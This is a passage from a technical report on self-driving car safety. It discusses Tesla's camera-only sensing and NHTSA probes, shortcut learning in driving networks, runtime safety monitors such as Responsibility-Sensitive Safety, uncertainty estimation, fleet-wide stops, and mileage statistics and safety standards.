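Varshney and Alemzadeh attribute the crash to "extremely rare circumstances", citing the truck's height, its white colour under a bright sky and the positions of the vehicles. White paint and a bright sky can defeat a camera, but they do not affect radar. Tesla told NHTSA that its emergency braking used both sensors and was designed to detect vehicles heading in the same general direction as the car, whether slow, braking or stopped. Although the two sensors relied on different physics, the braking system was not built to detect a trailer crossing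 the road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also said at the time that the radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to prevent false braking.

The circumstances were also less rare than they seemed. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a semitrailer and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla was still fitting radar to its cars at the time.

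A better detector might have prevented the Williston crash, but it wasn't the only possible remedy. Goldin reports in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* that investigators named two probable causes: the truck driver failed to yield, and the Tesla's driver relied too much on the automation and stopped paying attention. They also found that Tesla's design let him disengage from driving for long periods.

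### Cameras alone, or several types of sensor

Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Musk argued in August 2025 that radar and lidar make a car less safe because they sometimes disagree with the cameras, and the software then has to choose between them. Supporters add that people drive by sight, that road signs and markings are designed to be seen, and that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, which yields far more driving data.

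The objection about disagreement is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on what the sensors disagree about. If they give different distances to the same object, software can weight each reading by its reliability. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 50 metres, with a typical error of 5 metres, and radar measures it as 44 metres, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. Weighting each reading by one over its squared error gives an average of 44.06 metres, so there is little need to choose between the two sensors.

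The car's software needs a rule for when one sensor detects an object and the other detects nothing. Suppose each system has one false alarm per 1,000 miles, and the false alarms are independent. A car that brakes when either system reports an obstacle gets the low miss rates calculated earlier, but it has a false alarm about every 500 miles. A car that brakes only when both report one has very few false alarms, but it misses almost two objects in 10,000, about twice as many as either system alone. Adding a sensor can therefore make a car worse at detecting obstacles if the software requires both systems to report an obstacle before braking.

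False braking can cause rear-end crashes, but the US regulator NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking in Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This weakens the safety case for giving up a useful sensor just to avoid false alarms.

Waymo takes the opposite position. In August 2026 it called several types of sensor "indispensable" and said that more than 200 million driverless miles had settled the question. It argues that cameras, lidar and radar back each other up and that each has strengths the others lack. Those miles are good evidence that a car with all three can drive without a human. They don't show how well the same car would have driven without lidar or radar, because Waymo did not run that comparison. Comparing Waymo's cars with Tesla's doesn't isolate the effect of the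 sensors either, because the cars also differ in their maps, their software and where they drive.

### The investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility

The most direct evidence of cameras' weakness on real roads comes from NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Tesla system that a driver must supervise. The investigation began in October 2024 and concerns whether FSD detects when glare, fog or airborne dust has impaired its cameras and warns the driver in time.

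By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

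Radar is good at detecting moving vehicles ahead, and it could also have helped with the warning. A camera system has to assess the quality of its picture from the picture alone, and a bank of fog may look like an empty road. If radar is tracking a car 40 metres ahead and the camera network detects none, the mismatch is a sign that something is wrong.

Tesla has tried to solve the problem within the camera system. On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November, it began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, it said it could eliminate the effect of glare by counting photons directly from the camera sensor. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that change or which cars had it. Better processing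 can recover detail that earlier software discarded, but not light that fog scattered before it reached the lens.

In March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), a step that Bloomberg reported could provide the basis for a recall. In July, the regulator asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. In the same letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*,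 2026).

Calculating a crash rate from the nine cases would require knowing how far FSD drove in poor visibility, and NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. The suspected defect is FSD's failure to notice poor visibility and warn the driver, which Tesla might be able to fix without radar. NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla's public claims go well beyond this evidence. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Musk saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and a post by Tesla arguing that FSD can react safely to any scenario, however rare, because Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Even if that were true of rare events on a clear day, more driving data would not let a camera see through fog.

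A late warning is a problem in a supervised car, but a car without a driver has nobody to warn. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which also rely on cameras. They have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If its cameras can't show the way ahead, a Cybercab has to detect this early enough to slow down or stop by itself.

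### When an extra input makes driving worse

More information can also make a driving network worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares two identical networks that learn to copy the same driver. The first network's input includes the dashboard, and it learns to brake when the brake light there is on. The dashboard is covered in the second network's input, so that network has to learn from the road, and it drives better.

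Training rewards the mistake. Suppose the recording has ten pictures per second and the driver brakes for three seconds. The light is off in the first of the 30 braking pictures, because the driver has only just touched the pedal, and on in the other 29. A network that brakes only when the light is on matches the driver in those 29 and gets only the first wrong, where the driver had to decide to brake. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network never brakes.

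The dashboard was an illustration, but the researchers produced the same effect in experiments with simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they printed the player's previous action on the screen. Networks given this input predicted the expert's recorded actions well but scored worse when they played. An open-loop test would have missed the fault for the same reason that it gives overly high scores to planners that merely continue the car's recent motion.

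A car's own speed can mislead a planner in the same way as the brake light. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) described planners that stopped at a red light and stayed there after it turned green. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the planners had learned not to accelerate when their speed was zero. Training on more recordings made this failure more common, since they contained more of the same pattern.

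Later end-to-end models have the same weakness. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that planners given the car's speed could still produce reasonable-looking paths when their camera images were badly corrupted, but that a false speed reading badly disrupted the paths. The two models that Motzkus and Bernhard examined also receive the car's speed, acceleration and intended direction. In the autoencoder they chose for one model, each of these inputs had a feature that closely followed it, with an average correlation of 0.85. The information therefore reaches the last stage before scoring, but these correlations don't measure how heavily the planner relies on it.

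Engineers have reduced the problem in several ways:

- **Hiding the input at random.** For half of its training examples, Waymo's ChauffeurNet (2018) received the car's current position but not its past motion. Otherwise, the team warned, the network might stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. This wasn't enough by itself, and the team also had to add examples of the car recovering from disturbances.
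- **Making the network estimate speed from the picture.** Codevilla and colleagues added this task so that the network would learn visual signs of when a car should be moving, and it restarted more reliably.
- **Searching for the right inputs.** De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then tried out subsets in the game, or asked the expert about selected situations, to find one that worked.
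- **Letting the planner drive during training.** In self-play, a planner that waits for its own speed to change gets stuck, and training can correct it.

The first three still start from recordings of an expert, so engineers have to test the result in closed loop to see whether the shortcut is gone.

Varshney and Alemzadeh's advice to exclude inputs that are not causally related to the outcome works well for the brake light, which is an effect of braking. Engineers can cover it up because it contains no information about the road that the planner needs. Speed is harder to exclude because it is both a clue to what the driver was already doing and a reason to brake earlier. Without it, a planner could not work out its stopping distance. Removing the speed reading also might not remove the shortcut, since a network can estimate speed from successive images.

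One compromise is to withhold the car's speed from the network that proposes a manoeuvre and give it only to the part that calculates and checks the path. This only works if the choice of manoeuvre doesn't depend on speed, but many choices do, such as whether to stop when a light turns yellow.

Lidar and radar are less likely to cause this problem, because they mainly measure things outside the car that a driver should react to. But they also reveal how fast the car is moving past parked cars and buildings, so a network can learn the same shortcut from their data. Adding a sensor also doesn't guarantee that the planner will use it. For example, iPAD ignored its rear camera.

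## Explicit safety limits around a learned driver

A learned driver will still sometimes propose a dangerous path, even with more data and better sensors. Many companies therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the driver's proposals while the car is driving and can override them. Guan and colleagues list such safety filters among the structures that current end-to-end systems often keep.

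Suppose a network proposes passing a cyclist at 45 km/h from one metre away, and the monitor limits the car to 20 km/h within 1.5 metres of anything. The monitor could reject the path and request another, cap the speed at 20 km/h, or replace the path with its own, such as braking behind the cyclist. Any of these protects the cyclist, but the network will propose the same pass next time.

The monitor therefore controls the hazard without removing it, like equipment that keeps sparks away from an airship's hydrogen. A minimum gap is a safety reserve. Braking when there is no acceptable path is safe fail, the strategy Mohseni and colleagues assign monitors to.

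The main reason to accept such a design is that nobody knows how to make the network reliable enough on its own. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of US engineers and computer scientists, notes that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical software in other industries can have failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet counts errors per picture and a car takes many pictures of the same object, but even an error rate a thousand times lower would still fall far short.

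A monitor with a few dozen rules is small enough for people to read and test, and they can sometimes prove that it works under stated conditions. Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that George Pappas, the committee's chair, called safeguards against a network's mistakes the most immediate challenge in the field.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the best-known set of explicit limits, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. No set of rules can prevent every crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. The five RSS rules are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly,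 not to insist on right of way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid any crash that the car can avoid without causing another.

RSS turns these rules into distances and accelerations. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is:

d_min = [v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)]₊

- d_min is the gap between the front of the following car and the back of the car ahead.
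- v_r is the speed of the following (rear) car, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the following car brakes.
- a is the most that the following car might accelerate during that delay.
- b_min is the braking that the following car can be sure to achieve.
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead.
- The bracket with the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

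The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². The following car will brake at 4 m/s² at least, and the leader at 8 m/s² at most. The minimum gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If engineers change only the assumed minimum braking of the following car, from 4 to 6 m/s², the gap falls to 22 metres.

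If that assumption is wrong, the result can be a serious crash. A car that follows at 22 metres but manages only 4 m/s² will hit the stopped leader at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The other values matter too:

| Change from the first example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Leader might brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
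| Leader might stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Both braking figures halve, as on a slippery road | 70.5 m |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap falls below the minimum. Within its response time, the following car must start braking at b_min or harder, and it must keep doing so until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must stay stopped while the situation remains dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof works because a rear-end crash cannot happen before the gap becomes unsafe, and at that moment the following car still has just enough room to stop.

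The car can apply the rules to each nearby road user separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. Because it doesn't have to consider every combination of their movements, the check is fast enough to run continuously. The rules also don't depend on how the planner works, so a monitor can apply them even when the planner is an opaque neural network.

### What the distance rules assume

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the car ahead may brake harder than b_max, and that their guarantee then fails. A very high b_max would cover more cases, but in the extreme the following car would have to treat everything ahead as if it were standing still, which would block normal traffic. They want regulators to set such values because the values determine what a driver may assume about other people. Stating these assumptions openly is an advantage over a learned planner, which has similar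 assumptions built in that nobody can look up.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the formula in a joint project with Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. They found that even a car's own braking ability may be unknown. Hot or wet brakes, cold tyres and a downhill slope can reduce it, and a car in a tight bend has less grip left for braking. The car ahead may have upgraded brakes or better tyres, and how hard it brakes can depend on its driver's leg strength. If engineers assumed the worst for every value, the following gaps would be so long that few people would want the car.

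Their solution is to divide the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as dry and level roads, and prove safety separately for each. The car still has to identify which set applies, so the uncertainty remains. On a road with a patch of invisible ice, it could rely on a correct proof that assumes different conditions.

Koopman and colleagues also found a type of collision that the formula does not cover. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a truck that can manage only 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the car would stop well before the truck does. But the car gains on the truck during the car's response time and for a moment afterwards, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid a collision. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the following car's guaranteed braking was weaker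 than the leader's maximum. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover it. Even a short, readable formula may therefore omit a case, although reviewers can find the omission and correct it exactly.

Mobileye has also adapted RSS to brake automatically in cars driven by people. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), this version guarantees safety if everyone on the road follows the rules, but most traffic falls well short of that condition.

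### Waymo's validation layer

In August 2026, Waymo argued for a mixed design. It described the older approach of using separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and recognising green lights as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. The company now uses fewer, larger models but has not combined them into a single black box. A separate onboard layer checks every path the learned driver generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

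This layer may be less simple than that phrase suggests. Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It may contain fixed formulas for quantities such as stopping distance, but if a learned model decides when a formula applies, people may not be able to interpret that part of the monitor either.

Waymo also calls its validation layer independent. In December 2025, it described a single decoder in its foundation model that both generates paths and produces signals for checking them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the path and the check.

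Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety requirements at its scale of operation. Waymo has more driverless experience than most companies, so its judgement is worth taking seriously. But Axios noted that the industry standards Waymo wants also favour a company with its head start.

### NVIDIA's parallel safety system

Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes how NVIDIA runs an end-to-end driving model alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and carrying out the plan. NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified. The learned system runs Alpamayo, whose written reasons often fail to match the paths it plans.

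The classical system has two advantages over a monitor that depends on the main system's list of objects. It has its own perception, so it could detect an obstacle that the learned side misses, and it can plan, so it could take over the driving instead of only rejecting a path. Some of its parts may still be unreadable, because recognising pedestrians from camera images probably requires a neural network. The name Halos can be confusing because, as Turing Post explains, NVIDIA uses it both for the explicit guardrails beside the learned driver and for its whole safety programme, including hardware and testing.

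The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses NVIDIA's two systems for driver assistance, received the best overall safety score of the 49 models that the European testing organisation Euro NCAP assessed in 2025. That score also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, so it doesn't show how much the classical system contributed. Similarly, Waymo's crash record reflects its sensors, maps, driver and validation layer together. More useful figures would be how often each monitor intervenes, how often it is right, and how many dangerous paths it lets through.

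Rule-based refinement greatly improved Diffusion Planner's performance on nuPlan, which is some evidence for explicit checks. However, nuPlan provides perfect information about surrounding objects, which a monitor on the road does not have.

### How a car can estimate its own uncertainty

A car that could tell when its network was likely to be wrong could apply stricter limits at those moments. The obvious measure is the network's confidence score, but it can be very misleading. A classifier typically calculates a number z for each class it knows and converts these numbers into scores that add up to one:

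scoreᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a network that knows only vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians encounters a horse, and its numbers for the three classes are 6, 2 and 1. The score for "vehicle" is then about 98%. This means only that, by the network's measure, the horse resembles a vehicle much more than a bicycle or a pedestrian. The network has no class for "something else", so the score cannot show that all three answers are wrong. Mohseni and colleagues note that networks can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions differ from their training data.

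One alternative is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a rider will swing out around a van. For an ordinary cyclist, they give 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%. For a rider on a cargo tricycle, which was not in their training data, they give 35%, 40%, 87%, 90% and 98%. The average is 70% both times. The close agreement on the cyclist suggests mostly aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from differences in how riders behave. The wide spread for the tricycle suggests epistemic uncertainty, and a planner should be more cautious about it. But networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

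Engineers can get a similar estimate from a single network by running it repeatedly on the same input and randomly switching off different parts each time. If the answers vary widely, the network's output is less reliable. Mohseni and colleagues describe one steering network that needed 128 passes to produce this estimate. If each pass took 10 milliseconds and they ran one after another, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 18 metres before the estimate was ready. Running the passes in parallel would be faster but would need much more computing power.

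A third method is to detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing the network's internal description of a scene with those from its training data. The National Academies report warns that this can fail because networks tend to learn only the features they need for their task. If a network never had to distinguish deep water from a wet road, its internal descriptions of the two may be almost the same, and the detector would not flag a flooded road. Engineers can test a detector on unusual objects they know about, but they cannot check in advance whether those objects are representative of what the car will encounter.

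Engineers can also calibrate the estimates, adjusting them so that events given a 99% probability happen 99% of the time. The National Academies report describes prediction sets, which replace a single answer with a list that should contain the right one at a stated rate. If the list for an object ahead is "pedestrian or cyclist", the planner can prepare for both. The car can compare its prediction of someone's path with what that person did a few seconds later, so it could keep adjusting its estimates as it drives. However, the stated rate depends on the road resembling the data used for calibration. The report's committee also found no general method for more complex predictions, such as the future paths of everyone nearby.

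### Slowing down and looking longer

A car that detects high uncertainty can often reduce it. The committee gives the example of an object 100 metres ahead that the vision system cannot identify. The car should slow down and approach, because it may be able to identify the object from closer up. At night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new to it and looks capable of moving, the car should leave a very large margin around it.

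Slowing down helps even if the car never identifies the object. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 29 metres to stop, not counting any delay, while one travelling at 10 m/s needs about 7 metres. Halving the speed also cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter. Of a monitor's possible responses, slowing down comes closest to inherently safe design because it reduces the energy that makes the car dangerous. It is still a control, since the software has to detect the uncertainty and act on it.

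How strongly the car responds to a monitor's alarm should depend on how much harm a false alarm would cause. Suppose the monitor checks ten paths per second and wrongly rejects one safe path in a million. At 36,000 checks an hour, a false alarm occurs about every 28 hours of driving. Passengers may not notice if the car slows slightly in response, but if it brakes hard on a motorway, the car behind may hit it. Raising the threshold for rejecting a path reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor miss dangerous paths more often.

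When slowing down is not enough, the car needs to stop somewhere safe. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, which keeps the danger as low as possible once the car can no longer continue its trip.

### An obstacle that perception missed

A monitor that uses the same list of objects as the planner will approve a path through a pedestrian whom perception has missed. RSS, for example, cannot calculate a safe distance to someone whose position it never receives. Koopman and colleagues point out that its equations need correct measurements as well as correct physics.

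The defenders would give the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on separate sensing systems, and NVIDIA's classical system includes its own perception. The monitor has to detect only whether something is in the way, and engineers can prove when some lidar algorithms will do this successfully.

In Volvo's simulations of the 2018 Tempe crash, the car's own emergency braking usually avoided the collision. The simulations probably overstate the benefit because they assumed perfect sensors, but they still suggest that a simple, separate system can prevent a crash that a more complex driver fails to avoid, provided the simple system is allowed to brake independently.

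### A rule nobody wrote

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed and then drove into a flooded section of a Texas road with a 40 mph limit. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles as a result. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a potentially impassable flooded lane.

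The fault was therefore in the car's response as well as its detection. Waymo had described its separate validation layer four months earlier, but the car still drove into the floodwater. Water across a lane isn't a typical obstacle, and driving into it at reduced speed doesn't necessarily break a traffic law, so a monitor that checks for collisions and legal violations could approve the path unless it also had rules for floods.

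A similar problem led to another recall in June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's safety committee had begun a series of review meetings on 20 April, the day of the flood incident, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Even a written rule may not be enough to ensure safe driving. The law on school buses is explicit, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. To enforce the law, a monitor has to recognise the bus, track the arm and keep applying the rule until the car is no longer required to stop. If the monitor relies on learned perception, a perception error can make the rule ineffective.

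Defenders of mixed designs can reply that general limits, such as a rule against driving into anything solid, cover many situations nobody listed. Adding an explicit rule is also easier than training a new behavior into a large network, because engineers can state the rule, test it on past recordings and send it to every car. The National Academies committee wants companies to continuously detect new situations, collect data on them, and then retrain and retest the system.

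The flood recall shows that the process can take time. In May, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. In the meantime, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Keeping cars off roads that may flood is closer to Kletz's advice than any onboard check, because it removes the operation that creates the danger. But it reduces the service and works only if the company or the car recognises the conditions in time. The National Academies report warns that a system for detecting whether a car is within its operational design domain can make the same kinds of error as the rest of the car's perception system.

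### A stop that is itself dangerous

Stopping, the usual last resort, can create a new hazard. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stalled in Wuhan, China. Gioino (2026) reported that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and said cars had stopped in the middle of roads. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentioned videos of other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind.

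Industry insiders defended the stops as a deliberate safety strategy, according to a Chinese report that EVMagz cited. This defence is reasonable for a single car with a serious fault, because a car that can no longer detect the road could do far more harm by continuing. Nobody in Wuhan was injured, but the same fault stopped many cars at once, some of them in places where stopping was dangerous.

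A dead man's switch works well on a train partly because railway signals keep the next train at a distance. A car that stops on an elevated road is protected only by the attention of the drivers behind it. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs almost 70 metres to stop, even under firm braking. Under RSS, that driver would generally be responsible for hitting a stationary car, so a car could follow the distance rules and still endanger its passengers by stopping.

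Pulling over is usually better than stopping in place, but it requires working detection, planning and steering. A second driving system might be able to do it, but a monitor that can only brake cannot. Engineers can match the response to the failure. For example, a car that has lost one camera could continue slowly to the next exit, while one that has lost all its sensors may have to stop where it is.

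The cars in a fleet can also stop together without sharing an internal fault. EVMagz reports that Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in December 2025 after a power cut disrupted the traffic lights, which triggered the cars' minimal risk procedure. It may be sensible for one car to stop at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but if many do, they can block other traffic, including ambulances. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this, so engineers also need to test the effects of a large part of the fleet stopping at once.

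## How a design is shown to be safe on the road

A company can try to show that its cars are safe by pointing to a record of many miles driven with few crashes. It can also argue from the design, explaining how it controls each known hazard and supporting every step with evidence. A mileage record can be used for any design because it doesn't require knowing how the software makes decisions. An argument from the design depends far more on what people can find out about the software, so interpretability could matter more there.

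### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the probability of driving that mile without one. If every mile is a separate trial with the same R, the probability of n miles without a death is Rⁿ. A car that is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark could still have a clean record by luck. For a confidence level C of 95%, the record must be long enough that such a car would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

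Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −3.00, and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the shortest record that could support the claim, because it assumes that nobody dies. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for records that include deaths, the car would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

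Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The second row also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with none during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

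*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's calculations for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism applies to RAND's comparisons with human drivers, but not to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. Even for the comparisons, the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation, because a test of several billion miles would include dozens of deaths.

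Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since passed 200 million driverless miles, but largely by carrying passengers. It therefore collected this evidence after its cars were already on public roads, where other road users shared the risk.

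The human safety record that self-driving cars are measured against also changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. A self-driving car that was as safe as human drivers when a long test began might be less safe than them by the end.

### When the software changes

The formula assumes that R is the same for every mile, but companies update their software often. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, but only 10 million of them with the current software. The full record would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, while the miles driven with the current software would put it at about 30.

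Miles driven on earlier software are little help in judging a fault that comes with a later release, and Waymo's school-bus recall shows that this is a practical problem. According to NHTSA, the recall covered software from a release on 20 August 2025 until 5 November. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before that release.

Miles driven before a change still have some value as evidence, since most of the system may be unchanged. But to count them, engineers have to show that the change could not have made other parts of the driving worse, and they cannot show this from mileage. A readable planner makes this easier to show. If engineers change one branch of a decision tree, they can list the situations that reach that branch, or use the method of Wei and colleagues to find where the old and new trees differ most. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so a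 small improvement in how the car responds to school buses might also affect how it behaves at junctions.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list makes a related criticism of Kalra and Paddock. Their formula uses no information about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop a self-driving car without taking many precautions first. The contributor would ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had in the car.

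A simplified example shows how much evidence from a car's design and testing can matter. Suppose the car's true death rate is either 0.5 or 5 per 100 million miles, and this evidence makes engineers 90% sure that it is the lower one. The car then drives 50 million miles without a death. The chance of that is about 78% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one, so the engineers can now be almost 99% sure that the lower rate is correct. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, those 50 million miles would not be enough to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence.

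If the engineers had started only 50% sure, they would end up about 90% sure. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the quality of the earlier evidence, which a company has an incentive to overrate.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It presents the earlier evidence in a form that others can check. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, centres on the safety case. Koopman was the standard's main author.

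The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe on the freeways of one city, which engineers divide into narrower claims until they can support each one directly. One narrower claim might be that the car does not enter a lane that road workers have closed. To support it, engineers could argue that the company gives its cars a list of planned closures, that the perception system recognises cones and signs, and that the planner does not use a lane marked as closed. The evidence might include a comparison of the list with the road authority's records, tests of the perception system at real roadworks, and simulations of the planner.

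UL 4600 lists many hazards and common mistakes for companies to consider and requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a particular technology. It also calls for companies to keep checking their claims once the cars are in service. To check the claim about closed lanes, the company could count how often its cars enter one.

Narrow safety claims have a major advantage over claims about the overall death rate, because a small amount of driving can refute them. Showing that a car is no more dangerous than a human driver may take hundreds of millions of miles, but if the car enters closed lanes even a few times, something is wrong in the argument that it avoids them.

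A safety case can still be badly wrong. Its writers have to think of a hazard before they can argue that they have controlled it, and reviewers have the same difficulty finding missing rules. The writers may also look mainly for evidence that supports their claims.

### What the other standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, covers malfunctions. Engineers first identify what could go wrong and how serious it would be. They turn the results into safety requirements, and then into a software design and code. Each requirement must be traceable through the design to the code and the tests that check it. For example, if the brakes are required to respond within a certain time, a reviewer should be able to find the code that ensures this.

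A car can be dangerous without malfunctioning. A camera network may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian in fog. As Mohseni and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 does not account for a component that misinterprets its surroundings. ISO 21448 was written to fill this gap. It requires companies to look for situations in which the system's normal performance is unsafe, including ones they did not know about, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

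ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of a learned component, including its training data and its monitoring after release. It also calls for an argument that the component is safe enough for its purpose.

The UN's vehicle regulations are legal requirements in many countries, though not in the United States. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. It prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and incident reports once the cars are in use. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher standard than the average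 driver in crash statistics.

### Five gaps between standards and learned models

In 2019 Mohseni and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA, identified five places where learned models did not fit ISO 26262 and the early version of ISO 21448:

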